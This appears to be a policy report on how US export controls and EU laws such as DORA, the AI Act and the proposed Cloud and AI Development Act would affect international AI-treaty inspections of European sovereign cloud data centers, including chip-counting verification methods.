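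When a sale does need a license, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach demanding conditions. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms for selling certain chips to China. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. They must also verify the data center's physical security, its checks on customers, and its limits on remote access and on moving model weights (a model's trained parameters). An independent American laboratory must test the chips. BIS could set similar conditions for Europe, but it would first have to require licenses for sales there.

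### The program for approving data centers in advance

In October 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began offering to approve foreign data centers in advance, so that they could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the aim was to make exports quick and reliable to places that would otherwise need licenses. According to BIS, an applicant needed a credible plan or a track record on physical, cyber and personnel security, and could not have specified military or intelligence ties. The offer was part of the wider "validated end user" program, which also required companies to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

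The program's present status is uncertain. Its criteria were still in the regulations on 26 August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces them. But Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the data center program in November. BIS describes that step as rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. That rule only updated an existing program, so rescinding it could have left the 2024 version in place. Gayed's account is more specific, and a European operator should probably assume that the program is gone. French and German operators would lose little, since they can usually buy chips without a license.

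### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap by regulating the chips used to provide the service.

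Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center, "wherever located", that will give certain companies a significant volume of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it appeared in 2022, scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold, and fewer of the newer chips. A leading AI model needs a far larger cluster, so the rule covers customers well below that scale.

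The rule also applies when the use of a data center changes after the sale. Suppose a German operator bought 2,000 H100s for German carmakers and later rented 1,000 of them to the Munich subsidiary of a Chinese company. The operator would need an American license even though no chip would leave the building. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. Operators that were already providing such services when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

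BIS expects data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. In practice, a European operator with a large AI cluster now has to find out:

- where each large customer has its headquarters, and who ultimately owns or controls it;
- whether the customer passes computing power on to someone else, because indirect access counts;
- how much computing power the customers covered by the rule receive, including at other data centers that work together with this one as a single system;
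- what they use it for, if the operator wants to rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see.

The last item could be difficult in Brandenburg, where the Nitro system stops AWS staff from seeing what customers compute. AWS might have to rely on a customer's own account of what it uses the chips for. Checking who owns a customer should be easier, but it will matter more in Brandenburg than at Bleu, whose license already restricts who its customers can be.

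Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together. Sites qualify as linked if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. AWS's Brandenburg cloud is a separate partition, so it probably isn't linked in this way to AWS's ordinary regions.

These checks could leave an operator with records useful to an AI inspector, showing who owns its largest customers and how much computing power each one rents. The US government would not necessarily have the same records, because an operator with no customers covered by the rule does not have to apply for a license and so would not tell BIS about the rest of its business in an application.

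The rule may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data center deals "contestable".

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. Germany and France thus have a reason to make sure their operators comply with the American rule.

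### Why American inspectors need permission

BIS sends officials to check whether some exports are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks can take place before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive, and BIS posts export control officers abroad to carry them out. An officer needs Germany's consent to visit a German data center, even if the buyer has promised in a license or contract to admit American officials.

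BIS accepts this dependence in its policy but penalizes companies whose governments refuse checks. Under a memorandum of October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, where it would need a license for most American technology. China allowed some overdue checks soon afterwards, and that December BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List. It moved several Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had continued to prevent checks.

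The Chinese case is good evidence that the threat can work on a government that wants American goods. The Russian case shows that BIS could not force the visit when the government refused despite the threat. The threat would put strong pressure on Germany and France, because they have few other sources of advanced AI chips, but the United States would also be threatening allies that buy a great deal from American companies.

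An end-use check would cover less than an AI inspection. An officer could confirm that the chips on an invoice were in the racks, but would need wider access and the operator's records to find chips that were not on any invoice or to learn what the chips had been computing.

### When software updates stop

A cloud keeps running when its American supplier stops sending updates, because the servers are in Europe and the operator's staff can continue to use the version they have. AWS's staff did this for a few hours in the October exercise. Over weeks and months, however, the service would become less safe and less useful.

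The stages below are an inference from how companies maintain cloud software. The times are approximate.

| Time after the order | Likely problem | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| First days | No help from the supplier's engineers; features that run on foreign servers fail | Switch those features off and run the rest |
| First weeks | New security flaws become public and the supplier's fixes do not arrive | Disconnect exposed services, or write its own fixes if it has the source code |
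| Several months | Flaws accumulate; digital certificates and software licenses may expire | Renew what it controls and start moving customers |
| A year or more | Spare parts run short, and newer chips and AI models need software that the cloud lacks | Maintain its own version of the software, or replace it |

Security would probably be the first pressing problem. Microsoft releases fixes for its main products every month, and attackers compare the old and new versions to learn what was wrong. If Microsoft stopped supplying Bleu but continued supplying everyone else, attackers could use each release to find weaknesses that Bleu had not repaired. Most of the updates that Google makes to S3NS's components each day presumably do not repair urgent flaws, but S3NS's engineers would still fall behind quickly if they had to write the updates themselves.

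Some products also have built-in time limits. Azure Local is a Microsoft system that customers run in their own buildings. According to Microsoft's documentation, the ordinary, connected version must contact Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it goes longer without contact, existing virtual machines keep running but customers cannot create new ones. A version designed to run disconnected avoids this limit.

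Access to source code would give European operators more time. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give its European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. S3NS can already see Google's code. But engineers need practice with software this large before they can repair it safely, and the operators would have to build a team while customers were deciding whether to leave.

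Chips also depend on updates. The November rule covers the chips and their associated software and technology, so BIS could restrict the drivers that let programs use a chip. An existing AI model could still run on old drivers, but a new one might not run well.

An order to stop software updates would be a poor way to get an inspector in. It would hurt hospitals and ministries for months, and the US government would learn nothing about the chips from it. It would also weaken the data center's security just when the parties to an AI agreement might want the models there kept safe.

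### The prosecutor's email

Europe saw an early example of a US order affecting a cloud service at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, President Trump authorized sanctions on people connected with it, and the US government sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. US sanctions generally forbid American companies from providing services to sanctioned people.

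The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that the prosecutor had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft responded that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. It did not make clear whether it had disconnected Khan itself or the court had done so to protect everyone else's service.

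In both versions, a sanctioned official lost a Microsoft service and the court as a whole kept it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of a "kill switch" for an entire institution, but much better evidence that the US can cut off one person's service through a supplier, without a court order for data or anyone visiting a European building. German media reported that October that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body, so it evidently thought the risk serious.

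Microsoft should not be able to close a Bleu user's account, because Bleu's own staff control the service. If the US sanctioned one of Bleu's customers, Microsoft might still have to consider whether licensing software to Bleu counted as serving that customer. If the US sanctioned Bleu itself, Microsoft would probably have to stop supplying it unless the US government gave permission.

### The AI models suspended in June 2026

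In June 2026 the US government showed that it could withdraw an AI model much faster than it could gradually degrade a cloud. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

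Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not distinguish users by nationality in real time, according to an analysis for lawyers on Mondaq. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company complied but objected that the flaws found with it were minor and that other public models could find them too. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a transparent process for it.

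The restrictions ended in two steps. In a letter dated 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to customers the next day. The controls were lifted 18 days after the withdrawal, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

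The legal basis for the June order has not been published. BIS had long held that foreigners who only used software on an American server were not receiving an export, so an order against "access" is surprising. The AI Diffusion Rule had added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but BIS never enforced it and removed it in November. Removing the control does not clearly prevent another such order, because BIS can also impose license requirements on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022.

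How much such an order would disrupt a sovereign cloud depends on where the model runs and who can switch it off. European customers who use Anthropic's models through Microsoft have their requests processed in the United States, so they would lose access at once. A closed American model installed in Brandenburg might be harder to withdraw, but AWS would be under pressure to remove it, and AWS's European staff might have no legal reason to refuse. Once an operator has downloaded the weights of an open-weight model, the developer cannot take them back, so an order could only cut off later versions. The US would have less power to restrict a model from the French company Mistral, except through the chips it runs on.

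The suspension came nine days after the European Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the Mondaq analysis, foreign-controlled providers at the second of the act's four levels would have to guarantee continuity and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. AWS probably could not promise to avoid that exposure, because an Amazon subsidiary in Germany remains subject to US rules on its chips whatever its contract says.

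### What Washington could trade for an inspection

The US government could use its control of new chips to support an AI agreement. It could require licenses for large shipments to Europe and make each license conditional on a count of the chips, a record of large customers, or the operator's promise to cooperate with inspectors. This is an inference from existing US powers, and no published plan proposes it for these clouds.

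Under a simpler model that already exists, companies with US headquarters can receive advanced chips without a license in Singapore, Brazil and the other three countries added in November, if the exporter reports the shipments. Gayed says that the reports are monthly and that the first cycle began on 1 December. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. If Germany were added, US officials could learn how many chips sellers had sent to AWS in Germany without asking the German companies. Sales to S3NS or Bleu would need a license, because their parent companies are French.

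Such reports would give the US an independent figure to compare with a host state's declaration. They would not show whether the chips were still in the building, and they would miss smuggled chips and those that arrived before reporting began. Richardson and colleagues see American operators as a complement to export controls because operators can regulate computing power that companies have already installed. S3NS and Bleu have no American operator. The US can attach conditions to their next purchase, but for chips already installed it would mostly have to rely on the rules about resale and change of use.

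If France refused an inspection, the United States could delay chips, restrict software or withhold models until the refusal harmed France. None of these measures would authorize an American or international inspector to enter a French data center. France might decide that admitting inspectors under pressure would defeat the purpose of a sovereign cloud, and move to other suppliers over the following months.

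The US could obstruct a visit more easily than it could force one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. An international inspector might therefore need a US license before the supplier's engineers could explain the design of an American chip or of the software that measures its use. Germany or France could let the inspector count every rack while the license was pending.

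## What European law can demand of cloud operators

A host state can let inspectors into a data center even if the United States objects, but it needs a law to compel an operator that refuses to cooperate. European authorities already have several powers to inspect cloud companies or demand information from them, though lawmakers created these powers for other purposes, such as protecting banks and saving energy.

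The broadest power is in NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, which allows national authorities to inspect large cloud providers on site, including through random checks. The member state where a cloud company has its main establishment has authority over it, even if its servers are elsewhere. Officials can check how well the company protects its systems, but that would not normally require asking what a customer's AI chips are computing.

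### Inspecting the clouds that banks depend on

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives EU bodies the strongest inspection power. The act is meant to stop a technology failure from paralyzing the financial system. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate the technology companies that the financial sector depends on most. One of the three then acts as each company's "lead overseer".

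In November 2025 they designated 19 companies. The list includes Oracle, IBM and the European subsidiaries through which Microsoft, AWS and Google sell cloud services. It also includes Orange and Capgemini, which own Bleu; SAP, which owns Delos Cloud; and Equinix and Interxion, which rent out data center space. S3NS, Bleu and Delos are not on the list.

The lead overseer can demand documents, question staff and enter a designated company's business premises, including its operation centers. It can also seal rooms and records during an inspection. It must give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or where a warning would defeat the purpose of the inspection. The inspectors come from the EU authorities and national supervisors, so a Spanish or Dutch official could inspect a data center in Germany. EU states have therefore already accepted inspectors of other nationalities in their data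 centers, at least when those inspectors work for European bodies.

If a company refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the company.

The power covers only systems that help provide services to financial firms, so it would not cover a hall of AI chips rented to a start-up unless the same systems also served banks. It is unclear how far the designation of AWS's Luxembourg company extends to the German companies that own and run the Brandenburg site.

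DORA also provides for inspections through contracts, whether or not a provider has been designated. When a bank or insurer uses a cloud for a critical or important function, its contract must give it and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the provider. S3NS would have to accept such terms from an insurer that moved its core systems there.

Outside the EU, the lead overseer can inspect premises only if its work in the EU is not enough and four conditions are met:

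- it considers the visit necessary for its duties;
- the visit directly concerns services to financial firms in the EU;
- the company consents;
- the overseer has notified the foreign authority, which has not objected.

If European inspectors wanted to examine Microsoft's systems in Washington state, either Microsoft or the US authorities could refuse. An AI agreement could borrow the fourth condition, since it respects the host state's authority. The third would be a poor model, because it would let a company that was hiding something keep inspectors out.

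### What data centers report about energy

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kW of power must report every year. Sites used exclusively for defense or civil protection are exempt. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can draw about 10 kW, so roughly 400 of these chips would reach the threshold. The US rule on remote access starts at about 760, so the European scheme should cover some clusters too small for the US rule.

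Operators report to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme. They give the site's location, owner and operator, along with:

- its installed computing power in kilowatts and its floor area;
- its total electricity use, and how much of that goes to the computing equipment;
- its water use, waste heat and renewable energy;
- general measures of server capacity, storage and data traffic.

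Operators do not have to report the number or type of AI chips, who rents them or what they are used to compute. The server capacity figure that operators report comes from a general efficiency benchmark, so it is a poor guide to AI hardware. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, but it and the member states keep individual sites' figures confidential.

The scheme could still help a host state check a declaration. If an operator declared 500 AI chips but its computing equipment used enough electricity for 5,000, officials would have reason to investigate. They would learn less from a match, because ordinary servers use electricity too and chips can sit idle. Treaty partners would need access to the confidential figures to repeat the check.

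### What the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Most of the duties for these models fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. A cloud operator that only rents out chips is not the provider, though Amazon is the provider of its own Nova models.

Providers must document how much computing power they used to train a model, how long the training took and how much energy it consumed. If the training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. About 3,000 H100 chips would need roughly three months to perform that many operations at typical efficiency.

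Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The evaluators can request access to the model, including its source code, over a network or by other technical means. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

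One duty does concern the data center, since providers of models with systemic risk must protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks. To check this, the Commission could probably ask where the model is and how the provider guards the building. However, its powers over model providers do not include a right to enter the data center.

National authorities that check AI systems as products can enter a company's business premises under general EU product law. They might argue that these premises include rented space in a data center, but their investigation would cover only one product, not the rest of the building. The AI Act also excludes military and national security uses, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. An AI agreement would probably need to cover both.

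### Why outside inspectors need a new law

None of these laws gives a foreign or international inspector the right to enter a European data center. The laws give powers to European or national officials, who may use them only for each law's purpose and must keep what they learn confidential. Germany, for example, could not lawfully use a cybersecurity inspection as a pretext for counting AI chips for treaty partners.

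An operator could agree to a visit. To compel a visit, the host state or the EU would have to pass a law requiring operators to admit the inspectors, show them the relevant records and set aside conflicting confidentiality promises to customers. Arms control provides a precedent in a 1994 German law requiring companies to accept international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

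On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), COM(2026) 502, which would limit the clouds public bodies may use. It would also speed up permits for data centers, with the aim of tripling EU capacity in five to seven years. As Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) notes, a company could operate a cloud in the EU without one of the act's assurance levels, but it would need one to sell to most of the public sector.

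The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The table gives the main ones.

| Level | Location, staff and support | Foreign control | Software and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, infrastructure and customer data in the EU; support from abroad allowed with safeguards | Allowed, unless the home state makes providers report software flaws to it before anyone is known to have exploited them | Up-to-date security standards |
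| 2 | Staff and all support also in the EU; EU citizens available if the customer requires them | Allowed, if the provider prevents foreign access to data, disruption of the service and use of the owner's control to impose foreign sanctions | Full list of software components; audits of security-relevant foreign code; a plan for replacing foreign software; "substantial" security certificate |
| 3 | Staff must be EU citizens; support only from EU residents and companies free of foreign control | Forbidden, unless the Commission has recognized the foreign country | As at level 2 |
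| 4 | As at level 3 | Forbidden without exception | No foreign company may control how the software develops; "high" security certificate |

At levels 1 to 3, a public body can explicitly require its data to go outside the EU. At level 4, data that a risk assessment has identified as sensitive must stay in the EU. From level 2 up, providers must ensure that foreign companies do not train AI on data from the service.

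The criteria cover software but exclude hardware, so a cloud could reach a high level with American AI chips. But the chips' drivers are software, and Nvidia controls the development of its own drivers. If auditors counted drivers as part of the service, a cloud that uses Nvidia chips might fail level 4 even if its owner and cloud platform were European.

Level 1 would be the minimum for public bodies. Each member state would assess which public activities in areas such as health, energy, policing and defense matter to public order, and assign those level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate. A public body could make an exception if no suitable service existed, no suitable bidder came forward or the cost was disproportionate.

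Private companies would be free to ignore the levels at first. The Commission could later impose risk assessments and protective measures on companies in critical sectors, but a private cluster that trained AI models for private customers might never need a level.

### Who would audit and inspect

For level 1, the provider would assess itself. The national authority would review the evidence, but would automatically accept statements from small and medium-sized companies. For the higher levels, the provider would choose and pay an independent auditor and give it access to all relevant data and premises. The audit would need a review every year.

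The provider would send the audit report and its evidence to the authority in the state of its main establishment. If that authority intended to approve the service, it would pass the evidence to the other member states, which would have 60 days to object. The Commission would settle any disputes the member states could not resolve.

The European Commission suggests that auditors request the exact address of each site, a register of the equipment, records identifying each server and its location, and delivery documents. This evidence would be useful to an AI inspector because it could show the authorities of 27 states roughly what equipment a public-sector cloud runs on. As with SecNumCloud, however, it might not cover an AI cluster that the provider rented out separately.

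National authorities could inspect any premises a provider used for its business, but only in connection with recognizing a service and to investigate a suspected breach of the act. Only the state where the provider had its head office or registered office and exercised financial and operational control would have this authority. If a French provider had servers in Belgium, France would have authority, but French officials would have to ask their Belgian counterparts for information located in Belgium. The Belgians would normally have two months to respond.

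The proposal could also create an obstacle for international inspectors. The annexes define a "customer" as a public body and treat logs of who used the service, and when, as customer data. At levels 1 to 3, such data may leave the EU only if the public body explicitly requires it. An operator that let inspectors take a ministry's usage logs out of the EU might therefore risk its assurance level. Logs about a private AI company would not raise this problem, because only public bodies count as customers. Lawmakers could solve the problem with an exception for treaty inspections.

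The European Commission would also monitor the EU's computing capacity. The proposed indicators include the total capacity of AI-optimized equipment, measured partly in arithmetic operations. This indicator is the closest the proposal comes to counting AI chips, but it would produce only totals, and the article on monitoring does not oblige operators to report the chips at each site.

### Recognizing foreign countries

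American-controlled providers could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognized the United States as an associated country. A country would have to meet six conditions:

- the Commission has found its data protection adequate under the GDPR;
- it has no powers over providers that conflict with the Data Act's limits on foreign access to non-personal data;
- it cannot force providers to disrupt services or apply its sanctions, except where EU or national law accepts those sanctions;
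- it has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology;
- its market is open to European cloud services;
- it gives European providers equivalent access to public contracts.

The United States would almost certainly fail under its present laws. The adequacy decision for the US covers only companies that join a particular data protection scheme. The CLOUD Act conflicts with the second condition, the sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor show the difficulty with the third, and US export controls on chips and AI models conflict with the fourth. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom may have better prospects, since the Commission discussed its plans with all three, but it has not recognized any of them.

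### Where the present clouds would probably fall

No authority has assessed any cloud under the proposal. These placements are inferences from the published criteria and from what the companies have disclosed.

| Cloud | Probable level | Main obstacle to going higher |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Below 1 at present; 1 with changes | Logs and some AI requests leave the EU |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | 1, perhaps 2 | Amazon's ownership |
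| S3NS | 3, if it can do without Google's engineers | Google controls the software |
| Bleu | 3, with the same condition and a suitable security certificate | Microsoft controls the software |

Microsoft's service could satisfy much of level 1, which allows an American owner and support from abroad. But the criterion on customer data also covers metadata and telemetry, the technical data a service sends about its own operation. Microsoft analyzes security logs in the United States, and it turned on "flex routing" of AI requests by default for many customers, which hardly counts as an explicit requirement by a public body. Microsoft would also have to keep public customers out of its Swiss data centers, since Switzerland is outside the EU.

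AWS already keeps its operating staff in the EU. To reach level 2, it would have to stop consulting specialists outside the EU about difficult faults, and perhaps stop sending operational metrics abroad. It would also have to show that Amazon could not obtain customers' data. That data includes usage records, which AWS holds in readable form, so its case would depend heavily on its German directors' ability to refuse Amazon's requests for them.

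Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reads level 2 as requiring foreign-controlled providers to avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. The annex is slightly narrower, because it forbids using the owner's control to make the provider apply such measures. AWS could argue that US export rules bind its German companies directly, regardless of Amazon's instructions. An auditor might accept that argument, but AWS would still have to prevent the United States from disrupting the service.

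S3NS and Bleu would have to pass the foreign control test. Auditors would look at every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, at vetoes, and at commercial ties that give as much control as shares would, such as a very important long-term supply agreement "coupled with structural links". Google is a shareholder in S3NS and its main supplier, so auditors might examine it more closely than Microsoft, which has no shares in Bleu.

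The length of Bleu's license from Microsoft reassured the Commission when it approved the company's creation in 2023. It could now count against Bleu, because the new test treats a very long commercial relationship as a possible sign of control. Auditors at level 3 would also look for unjustified licensing restrictions, and Microsoft's license limits which customers Bleu can serve.

Even so, the annex allows joint ventures with foreign companies to qualify for "this level", which from the context seems to mean level 3. The harder condition for S3NS and Bleu may be technical support. SecNumCloud lets a supplier's engineers help under supervision, whereas level 3 excludes support from any company under foreign control, even if its engineers work in Paris. S3NS and Bleu would have to repair difficult faults themselves or find European specialists who know Google's or Microsoft's software well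 enough. Level 3 would also require administrators to be EU citizens, while SecNumCloud accepts any nationality.

The plausible candidates for level 4 are European companies that use their own or open-source software. Like S3NS and Bleu, they would still have to buy most of their AI chips from American designers.

### The dispute

The Commission argues that legal safeguards such as the GDPR are necessary but have not been enough to change Europe's dependence on foreign providers. European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. The Commission also says the special versions of American clouds "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign laws can still reach them and foreign decisions can disrupt them. It says most public services would not need the highest levels. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development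 Act (CADA)* describes the approach as based on risk and public purchasing rather than excluding foreign providers.

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, objects that the act would shut its members out of sensitive work because of their nationality. Writing for the Chamber in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, Heiber (2026) argues that the United States trusts European companies with its own security and that Europe should be equally open. The examples include Airbus, which helps build military communications satellites, and Thales, which supplies passport covers and border identity systems.

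The United States often requires foreign-owned contractors to shield classified work from their parent companies. One of Heiber's examples, the naval supplier Leonardo DRS, works under an agreement that limits its Italian parent's control. This resembles level 2 of the European proposal, which accepts a foreign owner if the provider keeps it at a distance. Heiber's argument is stronger against levels 3 and 4, which an American-owned company could not meet even with such separation. But a supplier that builds part of a satellite has less continuing power than one that runs a government's cloud, which someone could switch off.

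The costs are also disputed. An industry-funded estimate puts them at €115 billion over a decade, or €11.5 billion a year. For comparison, the EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to a Commission figure cited by Inside Global Tech. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, but some extra cost is likely, since clouds with the SecNumCloud qualification already cost more than unqualified ones. The Commission expects cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing to offset the costs to public bodies.

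The Commission had trouble making its economic case for the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* records that the board, which checks the quality of the Commission's analysis, gave a negative second opinion. The board later allowed the proposal to proceed. In its explanation of the act, the Commission mentions only the positive opinion of May 2026.

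Covington's lawyers worry that providers will not know which level they need until member states finish their risk assessments, and that public bodies may put off moving to the cloud in the meantime. States could also assign different levels to the same activity. For example, a hospital system might need level 2 in one country and level 3 in another unless the Commission intervened.

### Negotiations in late 2026

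The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before the act can become law. Covington's lawyers expect the assurance levels to be one of the main disputes. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June strengthened the case for the act, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the European Parliament want the Cloud and AI Development Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry compete. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the act as legislation in progress. It reported that several European groups supported the proposal and that the critics who considered it discriminatory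 were mostly from outside the EU.

The levels and their criteria may therefore change. Under the current text, member states would have a year after the act enters into force to name their authorities and finish their first risk assessments. Public bodies that then had to change clouds would get up to 12 months to move. The Commission's budget plan assumes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030.

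## What inspectors under an AI agreement would need, and who holds it

Even when a host state has a law that lets inspectors in, they still have to find the evidence. Most of it is in one place if a single company builds, runs and uses the data center, but in a separated cloud the local operator, the American technology supplier, the chip maker and the customers each hold part of it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of where AI chips are. Six would allow challenge inspections and five would use tamper-proof cameras, but only three would have inspectors rerun work that a data center had declared. The paper assesses technical feasibility and does not address sovereignty.

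### What a state would have to declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require each state to give a central technical body, within 120 days, a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

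Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the register would probably include any sovereign cloud that ran its own AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers much larger operations that run thousands of chips for months. Bleu's customers may never need that many. The threshold in a treaty would therefore determine whether inspectors had a reason to visit some of these clouds.

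Under the draft agreement, states would also report training runs before they began, and each report would include all the code and training data. New runs of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week. Data center operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would check these declarations by using cameras, measuring power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning the computations.

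The table matches this evidence to the companies in a separated cloud. It is an inference from their roles.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Where inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | Local operator or hardware owner | Sales records of the chip maker and server makers |
| Building plans and rack maps | Local operator or landlord | Construction records and a walk through the site |
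| Electricity use | Local operator or landlord | The electricity company's meter |
| Network traffic | Local operator, through the US supplier's software | Telecoms companies, for traffic that leaves the site |
| Camera footage and seals | Local operator for its own; inspectors for any they install | Entry logs |
| Machines rented, and for how long | Local operator | Customers' bills |
| Code, data and models from large training runs | Customer | Usually nowhere else |
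| Designs of chips and cloud software | Chip maker and US supplier | Independent laboratories, in part |
| Keys and escorts for a visit at short notice | Local operator or landlord | The host state can enforce entry |

Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China unfiltered, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run in writing, at the site. European governments would find this especially hard to accept. An American inspector could read the training data of a French ministry that had chosen S3NS to keep its data from the US government. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites, and other states could join the two powers on the governing council. A European government would probably insist on both.

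### Counting the chips

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an inspection could work. They write mainly about US export controls, but think the same methods could help monitor an AI agreement. Before the visit, the company hands over its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare the total with other records.

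In a separated cloud, the local companies could supply all of this without help from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But serial numbers are easy to fake. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors said the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels to replace the missing equipment, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check their escorts' identities and test whether the machines work. In a busy cloud, the operator would have to stop using some machines for customers' work during the test.

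Inspectors would also want a chip count that did not come from the operator. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, distributors and resellers, so it may know how many it sold without knowing where each one is. US export records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. A mismatch with the operator's count would justify questions, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a resale.

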